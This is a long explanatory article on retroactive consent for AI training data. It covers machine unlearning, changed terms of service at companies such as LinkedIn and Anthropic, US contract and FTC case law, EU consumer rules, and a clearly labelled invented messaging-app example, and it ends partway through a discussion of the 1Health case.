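# Retroactive Consent for AI Training Data: Changed Terms of Service, Model Deletion Orders and Machine Unlearning

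## What retroactive consent to AI training means

Retroactive consent to AI training is permission to train AI models on people's data that a company seeks, assumes or imposes after collecting the data under narrower terms. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, alleged in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* that the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, in September 2014, even though OkCupid's privacy policy ruled out such sharing unless users got notice and a chance to opt out. In April 2026 Clarifai reported that it had deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. It is unknown whether models derived from them survive elsewhere.

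Strictly speaking, the OkCupid case involves no consent, because the company never asked its users, before or after. Most companies now ask, or at least announce what they are doing. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega et al., 2025) attributes this to a shortage of data. Developers have already used the publicly available text online and are turning to privately held data, and companies have been quietly rewriting their terms to get it. In late October 2026, for example, *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) reported on new terms that would let Meta scrape users' data for AI, with a right for people in the EU and UK to object to certain uses "for now". By 5 November the terms were on pause, according to *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause* (Cole, 2026).

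### What a model keeps from its data

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training sets the weights. A program runs a batch of training text through the model, measures how far the predictions were from the actual next tokens, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with more batches, going through trillions of tokens for a large model, and the company then saves the weights as a file. Facial-recognition models learn from images through the same kind of small corrections. The training messages or photos are stored in separate files, which the finished model doesn't need, so deleting someone's photo from storage after training doesn't change the model.

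Subtracting the shift that one record caused does not fully remove its influence from a model, because every later shift started from weights that the record had already moved. Take a toy model with a single weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number in its training data. If the data are 8 and then 2, the weight moves from 0 to 4 and then from 4 to 3. Now the owner of the 8 withdraws it. Subtracting the 4 that the 8 added gives −1, but a model trained on the 2 alone would have a weight of 1. The 2 lowered the weight by 1 only because the 8 came first; by itself it would have raised the weight by 1. The correct weight is easy to recompute here, but for a model with billions of weights trained on trillions of tokens, recomputing them means running the training again.

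Nobody can locate a given training example in a model's weights and delete it like a row in a database, according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a paper by a large group of computer scientists and lawyers (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024). Engineers can remove the example from the dataset and train a new model from scratch, but at today's scale this often costs too much to be practical. Cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, mostly offer weaker guarantees of removal.

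How much a model retains of any one record varies a great deal. Most of what a useful model learns is general patterns, such as how people phrase an apology. But models also memorise a portion of their training data exactly or almost exactly, and someone with the right prompt can sometimes extract it. A model can also produce things it never trained on. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons-licensed images. It still draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse because those images include personal photographs from places like Disney World. Similarly, a model could produce a particular phone number from what it has learned about phone numbers in general, even if its makers had removed every copy of that number from the data.

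Removing a record's influence from a model's weights is different from output suppression, which stops a system from showing certain content. Bogen and colleagues suggest that output suppression might be beside the point in disputes about consent, since the complaint is that the company used the data at all. By the same reasoning, a model's inferences about a person may be unobjectionable if they rest on data the company obtained properly. This account of what people object to seems a little too simple. Someone who withdraws consent because they fear a chatbot will repeat their messages to a stranger also wants the outputs stopped, and retraining alone does not guarantee that.

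Developers also use fine-tuning and distillation to make new models, called derived models, from existing ones. In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as legal contracts, so the new model starts from weights shaped by the original data. In distillation, a developer trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. The developer doesn't copy the weights and need not train the new model on any of the original records, but it still learns much of what the older model had learned.

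Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, use "consent decay" to describe how the link between what a person authorised and what happens to their data weakens as AI output is used to train later models. They add that companies deploying those models often have no access to the original datasets, so they could not go back and ask people for consent.

### Four situations

What a person had agreed to when they handed over the data, and what changed afterwards, separates the cases.

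The simplest form of consent is given before data is collected. Until August 2025, Anthropic trained its Claude chatbot on a user's conversations only if the user had turned on a setting, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). If a prominent notice accompanies such a setting, turning it on is affirmative express consent, meaning agreement that a person shows by a clear act. Pistilli and Trevelin criticize even this kind of consent, describing a voice actor who agrees to narrate audiobooks and whose recordings are then used to train a model that can speak any sentence in that voice, including hate speech. They object to how far the permission reaches, even though the company has kept its word.

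A company can also change its policy for new data. Anthropic did this in 2025, when it showed existing users a pop-up and gave them until 8 October to choose whether to allow training. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* covered only "new or resumed chats and coding sessions". Wheeler classes this as an opt-out, meaning the company uses the data unless the person objects. GitHub, the code-hosting site, made a similar change. It announced in its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train on what users of its Copilot coding assistant type and receive on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, unless they opted out. The change did not apply to Business and Enterprise customers.

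A user who dislikes terms of this kind can opt out or leave before writing anything more, though it is doubtful whether silence or a hurried click amounts to agreement. The word "resumed" makes the terms less clearly prospective, because a reopened chat may contain messages typed months earlier, when training was off by default. Readers of such notices should check both the date the use starts and the date from which the company counts data as usable.

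Retroactive consent in the strict sense begins when a company applies a changed policy to old data, as LinkedIn did in Europe. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, warned in *LinkedIn and your data* (2025) that from 3 November 2025 LinkedIn would train its AI by default on members' personal data and posts, but not their private messages. The Dutch authority had "extreme concerns" and urged people to turn the setting off, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch privacy regulator sounds warning over LinkedIn AI plans*. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which leads on LinkedIn for the EU, examined the plan before it took effect. In its November statement, the DPC (2025) listed LinkedIn's concessions, which included using fewer types of data from a shorter period, and wrote that it had neither approved the training nor found it compliant. Opting out still works for data that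 no model has trained on yet, but people who posted years ago decided what to share under the terms in force at the time.

In the remaining situation, a person withdraws consent after training. LinkedIn's FAQ page told users that opting out "does not affect training that has already taken place", as Fortune (2024) reported, and Windows Latest (2025) found the same position in a LinkedIn support document a year later. The CNPD advised people to object before 3 November because afterwards the system could no longer "unlearn" their data. This is an overstatement, since a company can always train a replacement model, but it is accurate enough for users whose provider has no plan to do so. Pistilli and Trevelin observe that people can give consent in a moment but cannot withdraw it as quickly, although the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires withdrawal to be as easy as giving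 consent.

Atlassian, which makes the workplace tools Jira and Confluence, changed its customer terms from 17 August 2026 so that it can use eligible customer data to improve its apps and AI. According to the training company Enterprise DNA, Atlassian committed to removing a customer's data from its datasets within 30 days of an opt-out and to retraining any affected models within 90 days. If Atlassian does this, its opt-out will cover data already used for training, unlike LinkedIn's. Much will depend on which models Atlassian counts as affected.

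### Three questions and an invented company

A company or regulator handling such a case needs to know whether the new use is permitted, what the company must remove, and whether anyone can show that it has done so. Contract law, consumer protection law and data protection law test permission differently, so a change of terms can pass one test and fail another. If permission is missing, removal can mean anything from leaving the records out of the next training run to deleting the model and everything derived from it. Proving removal may be the hardest part, because a model's weights contain no list of the records that shaped them. In Clarifai's case, the public has little more than the company's word that the deletion took place. The Next Web reported that Clarifai certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April 2026 and told a congresswoman's office on 16 April that the models were gone too.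 The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) binds only OkCupid's operator and an affiliate, not Clarifai.

Companies seldom publish the numbers needed to illustrate these questions, so the following example is entirely invented. A messaging app has 10 million users and no end-to-end encryption, so the company can read messages on its servers. Of these users, 8 million joined under a promise that the company would use their content only to run the service. In March 2025, the company introduces new terms that allow training on all content, old and new, and 400,000 of the 8 million object. The company trained Model A on 10 trillion tokens, including messages from the 8 million and from the objectors among them. Model B is a fine-tune of Model A, and Model C is a smaller model trained on Model A's outputs.

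| The invented messaging app | Figure |
|---|---|
| All users | 10 million |
| Users who joined under the old promise | 8 million |
| Objectors among those 8 million | 400,000 |
| Training data of Model A | 10 trillion tokens |
| Tokens from the 8 million | 20 billion (0.2% of the total) |
| Tokens from the objectors | about 1 billion (0.01% of the total) |
| Computing cost of training Model A | $40 million |

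The 8 million contributors wrote an average of 2,500 tokens each, a little under 2,000 English words, and the objectors wrote about as much per person as everyone else. The new terms change the policy for both new and old data. An objector whose messages have already been used to train Model A is, for practical purposes, in the same position as someone who withdraws consent after training.

If the silence of the 7.6 million people who did nothing counts as agreement, the company has 1 billion tokens to deal with; otherwise, the figure is 20 billion. Either amount is a tiny share of the training data, and Model A has no corresponding part that the company could remove.

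Model B started from A's weights, so any effect the messages had on A carried over to B. Whether Model C trained on the messages is less clear. The company never gave it the message archive, but it trained on A's outputs, which may have included messages that A had memorised.

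## Checking whether changed terms of service bind existing users

The hypothetical messaging company must deal with either 1 billion or 20 billion tokens, depending on whether 7.6 million silent users agreed to its new terms. In the United States, this is mainly a matter of state contract law. A judge doing the full analysis asks what the company originally promised, whether it kept a right to change the terms, whether users had notice of the change and whether they agreed to it. If the company succeeds on those points, the judge also asks whether the change covers data it already holds, and whether its power to rewrite the terms is so broad that it never promised anything. The company has to succeed on every point, so judges often go straight to notice, where companies tend to be weakest.

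Most of the leading cases concern arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. A company that has added such a clause invokes it at the start of a lawsuit, so the judge has to decide early whether the customer agreed to it. The reasoning on notice and agreement carries over fairly well to AI training. Some of the other reasoning does not, because it reflects the special care American judges take to protect the right to a jury trial, which users don't give up by letting a company train on their messages.

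### What the company first promised

The company needs to know which terms each user accepted, and many companies cannot tell. In July 2025 a federal judge in California refused to send a dispute over wine discounts to arbitration. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's note on the case, *Addition of Arbitration Provision To Terms Not Binding Without Consumer's Clear Agreement* (2025), the supermarket chain Safeway never showed what its customers had agreed to when they joined its Rewards programme, sometimes many years earlier.

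An existing user may never have formed a contract with the site. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, twice refused to enforce terms that a website had merely linked from its sign-up screen. According to the law firm Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*, the court required reasonably conspicuous notice and an unambiguous sign of agreement, and found neither in *Godun v. JustAnswer*. A user in that position never accepted a clause allowing changes, but may also have trouble suing to enforce the promises in the same document.

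Companies' promises about data often appear in their privacy policies, and US courts disagree about whether a privacy policy is a contract. In 2019, the contracts scholar Gregory Klass tried to replicate a count of decisions that supposedly showed most courts treating privacy policies as contracts. He found fewer relevant decisions than the original count, and a smaller share of them treated the policy as a contract.

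### The right to change the terms

Nearly every set of online terms includes a clause reserving the right to change them. The California Court of Appeal's *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998) shows that such a clause may have little effect. From June 1992 the bank sent credit card customers half-page inserts with their monthly statements, announcing that disputes would go to arbitration or a court-appointed referee whenever either side asked. The new rule would apply to "all past and future transactions" of customers who kept using their accounts. The bank relied on a clause in the card agreement that let it change "any term, condition, service or feature" at any time.

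The bank won at trial but lost on appeal. The appeal judges reasoned that customers who accept a change clause accept changes only to subjects their contract already covers. The card agreement's roughly seven pages covered interest, fees, payments and billing errors, but not how or where the parties would settle a legal claim. The bank could therefore use the clause to raise its fees, within reason, but not to add a new kind of term by sending a notice. The judges also read the ambiguous wording against the bank, which had written it, and found that customers had not clearly waived a jury trial.

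Read narrowly, this reasoning could help a company that wants to train on old messages. If the company promised to use messages only to run the service, its original terms covered the use of messages, and it can describe the new terms as a change to an existing subject. But the judges also reasoned that a company with a one-sided power to change a contract must use it in good faith, and that it fails to do so when it tries to "recapture" an opportunity it gave up in making the contract. This reason fits the AI case better, because a company that promised to use messages only to run the service gave up the opportunity to use them for anything else.

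*Badie* is a California decision, and judges elsewhere have been less sympathetic to customers who overlook notices of changed terms. In *Hutcherson v. Sears Roebuck & Co*, which concerned an arbitration clause in an amended credit card agreement, the Illinois Appellate Court began its opinion by calling the case a reminder that people should read their mail.

### Notice

The Ninth Circuit ruled in *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007) that posting new terms on a website is not notice to existing customers. Joe Douglas had bought long-distance telephone service from America Online, and Talk America later took over that business. Talk America added extra charges, an arbitration clause, a ban on class actions and a choice of New York law, and posted the revised contract online. Douglas said nobody told him. He kept using the service for four years, and because the company charged his credit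 card automatically, he had no reason to visit the website.

In Douglas v. Talk America (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that customers do not have to keep checking whether the other side has changed their contract. It reasoned that a revised contract "is merely an offer", and nobody can accept an offer without knowing about it. Continued use might count as acceptance, but only after proper notice. The court added in a footnote that without notice, Douglas would have had to compare every word of the posted contract with his own, every day.

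The judges did not say what the original contract said about changes. Goldman (2007), in *Douglas v. Talk America Revisited*, complained that this left lawyers unsure how far the ruling went. A company could still argue that its own customers had agreed in advance to changes without notice.

In *Rodman v. Safeway, Inc.* (2015), the Northern District of California rejected the argument that customers can agree in advance to future changes in a company's terms. Safeway ran a grocery delivery site, and the judge read its terms as promising the prices of the physical store that filled the order. Safeway began adding a markup in April 2010. In November 2011 it edited the terms to say that online and store prices might differ, but notified nobody. It relied on a clause reserving the right to amend the terms "with or without notice", which customers had accepted by ticking a box when they registered.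 The judge answered that "consumers cannot assent to terms that do not yet exist". Because Safeway knew when it had changed its terms and customers did not, it was up to Safeway to tell them, which it could have done by emailing them all or asking them to click to accept.

Safeway sent an email in August 2012, but the judge gave it no weight. The email didn't mention the terms, went only to people who had opened a Safeway.com email in the previous six months, and said that prices "may differ" when Safeway always charged more online. The terms the customers had registered under still applied. On appeal in 2017, the Ninth Circuit agreed that the clause did not let Safeway amend the terms without notice, and noted that Safeway had cited no California authority to the contrary.

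### Silence, continued use and the opt-out email

It is harder to tell whether users are bound when an email describes the new terms and gives them some weeks to opt out. Recent rulings on this question conflict, including some from the same court.

In the wine case, Safeway emailed Rewards members on 6 May 2024 about updated terms that included an arbitration rule, giving them 30 days after their next purchase to opt out. All the plaintiffs bought something within a week, and none opted out by the deadlines in early June, according to the Northern District of California's *Tempest v. Safeway, Inc* (2025). They said they learned of the change in November, when Safeway tried to enforce it. Loeb & Loeb report that some never received the email or found it had gone to a junk or promotions folder, and that one had not used the address in years. The judge held that sending an email did not prove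 that customers had seen or accepted the terms. Their later shopping did not prove it either, since members could use the programme without visiting the website. Earlier decisions from the same district, involving Dropbox and the dating app Bumble, also required some affirmative act before emailed changes bound existing users, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Time to Rethink Amending Online Agreements* (2022).

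The Ninth Circuit then reached the opposite result in *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile*, decided in March 2026. Tile, which makes small tracking devices, had emailed its users in October 2023 under the heading "Updated Terms of Service and Privacy Policy", with a link to the new terms. Anyone who used the app from 26 November would be agreeing to them. One plaintiff later found the email in a spam folder and the other said she never saw it, but both opened the app after that date, and the judges held them to the new terms. *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email*, on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, describes two factors in Tile's favour: users who register an email address should expect updates there, and the message was clear. The judges weighed these against the fact that Tile could have shown a pop-up that users had to click. Goldman thinks they made up this balancing test and ignored the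 amendment provisions in Tile's own terms. The judges declined to hold that a mass email is always enough, and the decision is not binding precedent.

In August 2026, Ninth Circuit judges returned to something like the older view in another unpublished decision. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher sent an employee named Rickes four emails about an arbitration agreement that would apply unless he opted out within 45 days. The company could not show that he had viewed any of them. Rickes kept working there without opting out, and the judges held that this was not agreement because "silence alone does not constitute assent".

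The two appeal decisions can be reconciled, because Tile's users used the product after the date in the notice, whereas Rickes only kept his job. But Safeway's customers also used its service, and they won. A cautious company would conclude that an email can bind users who demonstrably opened it and then used the service, but may not bind anyone else. A pop-up that users must click is easy to add and would avoid most of the dispute, at least for people who still open the app.

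The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law US courts often follow, tried to settle the matter in its *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts*, approved in 2022. Under its rule, a company can change its standard terms in a continuing relationship if customers get reasonable notice of the change and a reasonable chance to read it and to reject it in favor of the old terms. Customers who carry on without rejecting the change may count as having agreed. The company must also act in good faith, and the change must not undermine a promise that formed part of the original bargain.

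Consumer advocates and a group of state attorneys general had attacked an earlier draft because it let notices that few people read count as agreement. They were right about how people treat such emails. For AI training, though, the rule is stricter than the ruling in Tile's favour. A company that lets users only accept the new terms or leave would fail, because closing an account is not the same as staying on the old terms. A company that had attracted users with a privacy promise might also fail.

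### Data the company already holds

Agreement to new terms can cover the future without covering the past. In *Badie*, the California Court of Appeal discussed a 1924 decision about savings accounts that is close to the AI problem. A bank had promised interest on deposits, then amended its rules to stop paying it on accounts dormant for ten years. The original agreement let the bank amend its rules without notice or consent, but the 1924 court refused to apply the amendment to depositors who had neither been told of it nor agreed to it. The court remarked that if the bank had given notice, the changed rules would have governed deposits made afterwards.

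Messages are like deposits in this respect. Someone who keeps writing after a clear notice has arguably written the later messages on the new terms, but the notice came too late to affect the decision to write the earlier ones. To use those, the company needs a real agreement that covers them, so the notice should mention them. The comparison with deposits is only an analogy, because the earlier judges' remark concerned bank interest and was not part of what they had to decide.

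Companies' notices have treated old data differently. In March 2023 the video-call company Zoom added to its terms a broad licence to use customers' content for purposes including machine learning and training, without distinguishing existing content from new. When users noticed in August, Zoom first promised not to train on audio, video or chat without consent, then within days ruled out training on customers' communications. LinkedIn's 2024 opt-out did not affect training that had already taken place.

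Anthropic's 2025 terms are the easiest of these to defend under contract law, because they exclude old chats that users don't reopen. A user who reopens one after seeing the pop-up has at least done something that brings it under the new terms, though perhaps without realising it.

### Promises that a company can cancel at will

A promise that the promisor can cancel at will is called illusory, and courts will not enforce it. Texas law applies this rule to arbitration clauses. In *Harris v. Blockbuster Inc* (Northern District of Texas, 2009), customers sued the video rental company Blockbuster under a federal video privacy law for passing records of their online rentals to Facebook, which showed them to the customers' friends. Blockbuster invoked the arbitration clause that the customers had accepted with a click. But its terms also let it modify anything in them, "including without limitation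 the Privacy Policy", at any time, with or without notice and with immediate effect, so the court held the arbitration clause illusory and unenforceable.

The judge held the arbitration clause illusory because nothing stopped Blockbuster from rewriting it and applying the new version to disputes that had already arisen. Blockbuster had never tried to do so, but the judge found that having the power was enough.

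Giving notice doesn't cure this, according to *Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness, USA* (2012), a decision by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. John Carey, a former sales representative, sued the gym chain over unpaid overtime. He had signed for an employee handbook that required arbitration and gave the company the right to "revise, delete, and add to" it. The company argued that no change could bind an employee until he had received notice and accepted it by staying in the job. The judges agreed that notice and acceptance were necessary but held that they were not sufficient, because the company could still have escaped arbitration in a dispute already under way by giving ten days' notice. The handbook didn't mention retroactive changes, and the judges read that as allowing them.

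The judges contrasted this with arbitration terms that the Texas Supreme Court had upheld for Halliburton, an oil services company. Halliburton could not apply an amendment to a dispute it already knew about, and it could end the arbitration programme only after ten days' notice and only for later disputes. A company could similarly write its terms of service so that changes apply only to user data collected after they take effect.

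How *Carey* applies to ordinary consumer terms is less clear. A gym member later relied on it before the Fifth Circuit to challenge her membership agreement, which let the chain change policies and club rules without notice. The district court in her case had noted that *Carey* was about arbitration.

Arguing that a promise is illusory can also hurt users who object to AI training. Blockbuster's customers wanted to void an arbitration clause, but these users want to keep the old privacy promise. If a judge called that promise illusory because the company could always have changed it, they would have nothing to enforce. Their better argument comes from *Badie*, where the judges avoided this result by reading limits into the power to change the terms. Under that reading, the promise has force because the company can't simply cancel it. *Harris* and *Carey* are more useful earlier, for getting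 out of arbitration and into court.

### European contract rules

Under EU law, the clause that lets a business change its terms may itself be unfair, and an unfair term doesn't bind the consumer. The annex to Directive 93/13 lists consumer contract terms that may be unfair. Item 1(j) covers terms that let a business alter the contract unilaterally without a valid reason specified in the contract, and item 1(k) covers terms that let it alter the characteristics of the product or service in the same way. The list is indicative, so a national court still has to assess the particular clause. A clause that reserves the right to change "these terms at any time" without giving a reason is clearly open to challenge.

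The annex exempts open-ended contracts from item 1(j) if the business has to give reasonable notice and the consumer is free to end the contract. This exception is of limited help to a messaging company, because leaving keeps a user's future messages from the company but does not undo past disclosures.

Article 19 of Directive 2019/770 on digital content and services sets separate rules for changes to a service that a company supplies over time. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, the consumer must not pay extra, and the company must explain the change clearly. If the change harms the consumer's access to or use of the service in more than a minor way, the consumer can end the contract, normally within 30 days, unless the company lets them keep the unmodified service at no extra cost. Training a model on old messages may leave the app working as before, so a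 company could argue that article 19 doesn't apply. The GDPR takes precedence over this directive for personal data, so the dispute over Meta's training notice in Europe has been mainly about data protection law.

### Suits over AI-training terms

The most informative US case so far is *Pierce v. Photobucket*, against a photo hosting site that most of its users abandoned after 2017. According to *Colorado Federal Court Allows Privacy and AI Training Claims to Proceed*, an alert from the law firm Olshan, the plaintiffs allege that Photobucket's chief executive announced plans in 2024 to license more than 13 billion user photos for AI training and facial recognition. *Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the company sought permission by emailing its old users to ask whether they wanted to keep or delete their accounts. Anyone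 who clicked, even to delete their account, was shown new terms that allowed the company to derive biometric information from the photos for AI purposes. Users had 45 days from 22 July 2024 to opt out. Photobucket maintains that it has not gone ahead with these plans.

In March 2026 the judge decided whether the new arbitration clause bound people who had not logged in for a decade or more. One plaintiff, Pierce, had accepted the 2008 terms, which treated "continued use" as acceptance of changes, and had last logged in during 2014. The judge held that leaving photos on a server is not continued use, and reached the same result for another user, Cumming, who had stopped using the site by 2013. But he held Niki Hughes to the 2024 terms, although she had last logged in no later than 2011. His reasons were that the 2006 terms advised her to check the site periodically for changes and that she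 had not opted out.

Goldman could find no convincing difference between Pierce and Hughes. Pierce's terms also told him to review the agreement regularly. The result may be explained by the different state laws that applied and by Hughes's admission that she received emails about the change. The Hughes ruling looks like the outlier, since she was under California law and the Ninth Circuit had said in *Douglas*, a California case, that customers need not keep checking for changes.

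The judge sent part of Hughes's case to arbitration and paused the rest until the arbitration ends, as Bloomberg Law's *Photobucket Can Arbitrate Some Claims in Biometric-Privacy Suit* (2026) also reported. Nobody has ruled on whether the AI terms themselves were valid.

In January 2025 a LinkedIn Premium subscriber sued the company in California, alleging that it had disclosed private messages for AI training. The subscriber dropped the case within days, after LinkedIn denied doing so. The subscriber had inferred the training from changes to LinkedIn's policies, and outsiders usually have little other evidence.

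### Why contract claims seldom end in deletion

Contract law normally uses money to put the injured side where it would have been if the other had kept its promise. This worked well against Safeway, whose customers did not need the company to undo anything. The markup was 10 cents on items under a dollar, 20 cents on items from $1.00 to $1.99, and so on, so each customer's loss could be calculated from past orders.

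Messages in a training set have no such price. If the messaging company divided Model A's $40 million computing cost by share of tokens, the 8 million contributors' 0.2% would come to $80,000, or one cent each. This is a poor measure of what privacy is worth, but a company's lawyers might propose something like it. Users could instead ask for what an AI company would have paid for the data. The alleged Photobucket plan suggests that a market exists, but bulk prices for 13 billion photos would still leave each person with very little, and a user would also have to show that a buyer would have wanted their photos in particular.

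If the training hasn't happened yet, a claim for money may fail at the outset, because federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury. Photobucket (2025) argued in its motion to dismiss that the mere possibility of future harm was not a concrete injury, and the judge allowed the plaintiffs to seek only equitable relief (court orders such as injunctions), not damages. Privacy plaintiffs therefore prefer statutes that set a fixed amount of damages. The video privacy law in the Blockbuster case provided for $2,500 per violation, and the Photobucket plaintiffs pleaded an Illinois law on biometric data.

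A judge can order a company to perform its promise when money would be an inadequate remedy, and money is often found inadequate because the loss is hard to price. This is probably the best route to deletion under contract law. A user who asks for their messages to be removed from the company's dataset has a reasonable chance, because removal is a small burden on the company. A user who asks for a model to be destroyed or retrained will face the objection that the burden is disproportionate, since a $40 million training run would be weighed against a loss of about a cent. A class of 8 million users would be better placed than one person, but many terms ban class actions. Regulators don't have to prove each user's loss, which is one reason the FTC's position on changed terms matters more in practice than most private suits.

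### The messaging app under two notices

Suppose it is March 2025, California law applies to the invented company's users, and its original terms let it "change these terms at any time". The company could email all users, explain that it will train on their old and new messages, and give them 30 days to opt out without losing their accounts. Or it could edit the terms on its website without telling anyone, in which case the 400,000 objectors would have to learn of the change some other way.

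| Users who joined under the old promise | Email with a 30-day opt-out | Silent edit |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 objectors | Old promise stands | Old promise stands |
| Silent users who opened the app afterwards | New messages probably covered, old messages doubtful | Old promise very likely stands |
| Silent users who never came back | Old promise very likely stands | Old promise very likely stands |

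Under *Douglas* and *Rodman*, a silent edit to the terms binds no existing users, whatever the change clause allows. All 20 billion tokens and any new messages remain under the old promise.

Whether the email bound users is a closer question. The objectors refused the offer, so the company broke its promise when it trained Model A on their 1 billion tokens. Among the other 7.6 million, the people who opened the app after the deadline look like Tile's users. Unlike a supermarket, a messaging app has server logs that show who came back and when. The people who had stopped using the app look like Pierce and Cumming, and only the odd ruling on Hughes would help the company argue that they were bound.

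Even for active users, the company's claim to the old messages is weak, because it promised to use them only to run the service and now wants to use them for something else. The email helps its case by expressly mentioning old messages and letting people refuse without losing their accounts, which is more than Bank of America offered. A judge who followed the ruling in Tile's favour might accept that, but one who followed *Tempest* would want evidence that each person saw the email. The company probably has that evidence only for people who opened it or clicked the link.

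The company should therefore sort the 7.6 million by what it can prove from its logs before deciding how many tokens are affected. If it never kept those logs or has deleted them, the safe assumption is that 20 billion tokens are affected.

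## Checking a change of terms against US consumer protection law

The messaging company could win the contract dispute over its new terms and still break federal law. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the FTC can enforce it without showing that a user had a contract, so it need not settle whether a privacy policy is a contract. A clause reserving the right to change the terms is not a complete defence. Users cannot sue under Section 5, so they need the FTC to act or a state law that gives them a claim.

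### Deception and unfairness

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a company deceives consumers if it makes a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead people acting reasonably. A statement or omission is material if it is likely to affect what people do, such as whether they sign up. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

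A company that promises to use messages only to run its service, and then trains a model on them, has an obvious problem under this test. It may reply that the promise was true when it made it and that it announced the change before acting on it. This is a good reply for messages people write after a clear announcement, but the FTC's position is that the promise still covers anything people handed over while it was in force.

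A practice can be unfair even if the company told no lies. Under the statute, the FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. When a change applies to old data, the second element is the FTC's strongest point, because users cannot go back and choose not to write the earlier messages.

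Injury is harder to prove. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness excludes trivial and speculative harms and, ordinarily, emotional distress, although a small harm to many people can be substantial. Someone whose messages helped train a model may never suffer a harm they can identify.

### Gateway Learning

The FTC first applied these tests to a changed privacy policy in its case against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading products. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004), the company promised on its website not to "sell, rent or loan" customers' personal information without their explicit consent, and never to give anyone information about children under 13. It also promised that if its practices changed materially, it would notify customers on the site or by email and let them opt out.

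In April 2003, Gateway began renting customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories to marketers, along with the age range and gender of their children. On 20 June, it posted a new policy saying that it might share names, addresses and phone numbers with "reputable companies". It did not notify customers of the change in any other way. Around 1 July, it suspended the rentals, which had earned it about $4,608.

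The FTC alleged two counts of deception, one for breaking the promise not to share data and one for breaking the promise to give notice. It also alleged that applying the new policy to data collected under the old one was an unfair practice. This last count covered only the rentals after 20 June, about eleven days of business. It matters most for AI training because it would have applied even if Gateway had waited for its new policy before renting any data.

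Gateway settled without admitting a violation, and the commissioners accepted the deal 5–0, according to the FTC's announcement. The company had to give up the $4,608, and it could not share the old data without opt-in consent or apply future material changes retroactively without consent. Howard Beales, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." The settlement was stricter than Gateway's own policy, which had promised customers only a chance to opt out of later changes.

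A settlement of this kind, called a consent order, binds only the company that signs it. Visa nevertheless asked the FTC to confirm that the opt-in standard did not apply under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy. The FTC (2004) replied that the order did not interpret that law. Visa's letter suggests that large companies were already reading the order as a sign of what the FTC expected from all companies.

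### Facebook

Facebook's case is a warning to companies that plan to rely on a pop-up. In November 2009 it changed its privacy policy to treat some information as publicly available, including users' names, profile pictures, genders, friend lists and the pages they followed. From 8 December it applied the change to information that users had already provided and in many cases restricted. According to the complaint, printed in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, Facebook overrode the choices of about 586,000 users who had blocked their friends' apps from seeing any of their profile.

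Facebook made every user click through a multi-page notice called the Privacy Wizard, which advertised "more control" and offered a choice between recommended settings and the user's "Old Settings". Facebook disclosed there that some information, "like your name and current city", would be public, but did not adequately disclose that the old settings could no longer hide a friend list, or that a choice to show the list only to friends would lapse. The FTC alleged that this was deceptive.

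The FTC separately alleged that the retroactive change was unfair, and here it could describe concrete injuries. A public friend list could reveal someone's sexual orientation or political views to an employer, and strangers might work out where a user lived from where their friends lived. The FTC alleged that Facebook had made the change without users' "informed consent", and it did not count a click on a misleading screen as consent.

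Outside complaints helped bring about the case. *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*, a timeline by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, records that EPIC and several consumer organisations complained to the FTC nine days after the December change. Earlier in 2009, Facebook had restored its old terms of service when EPIC was about to file another complaint.

The FTC proposed a settlement with Facebook in late 2011 and made it final in July 2012, with one commissioner dissenting. Before sharing restricted information with a third party in a way that materially exceeds a user's privacy settings, Facebook must tell the user clearly, outside any privacy policy or terms document, and obtain affirmative express consent. It must also keep records of each user's consent for three years. This part of the order covers only sharing with third parties, so Facebook would not need consent under it to train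 its own model on the same information.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek penalties when a company breaks an FTC order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle Justice Department claims that it had broken such an order by letting app developers continue to collect data about users' friends.

### 1Health

The genetic testing company 1Health, formerly Vitagene, reserved a broader right to change its policy than Gateway did. Until April 2020 it promised to share customers' personal information only in limited circumstances, such as when customers consented or when their doctors or the laboratories analysing their samples received it. The policy also let the company change these terms "at any time". 1Health said it would announce material changes by posting the new policy or through the service, and anyone who used the service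 afterwards would be agreeing to the new policy.

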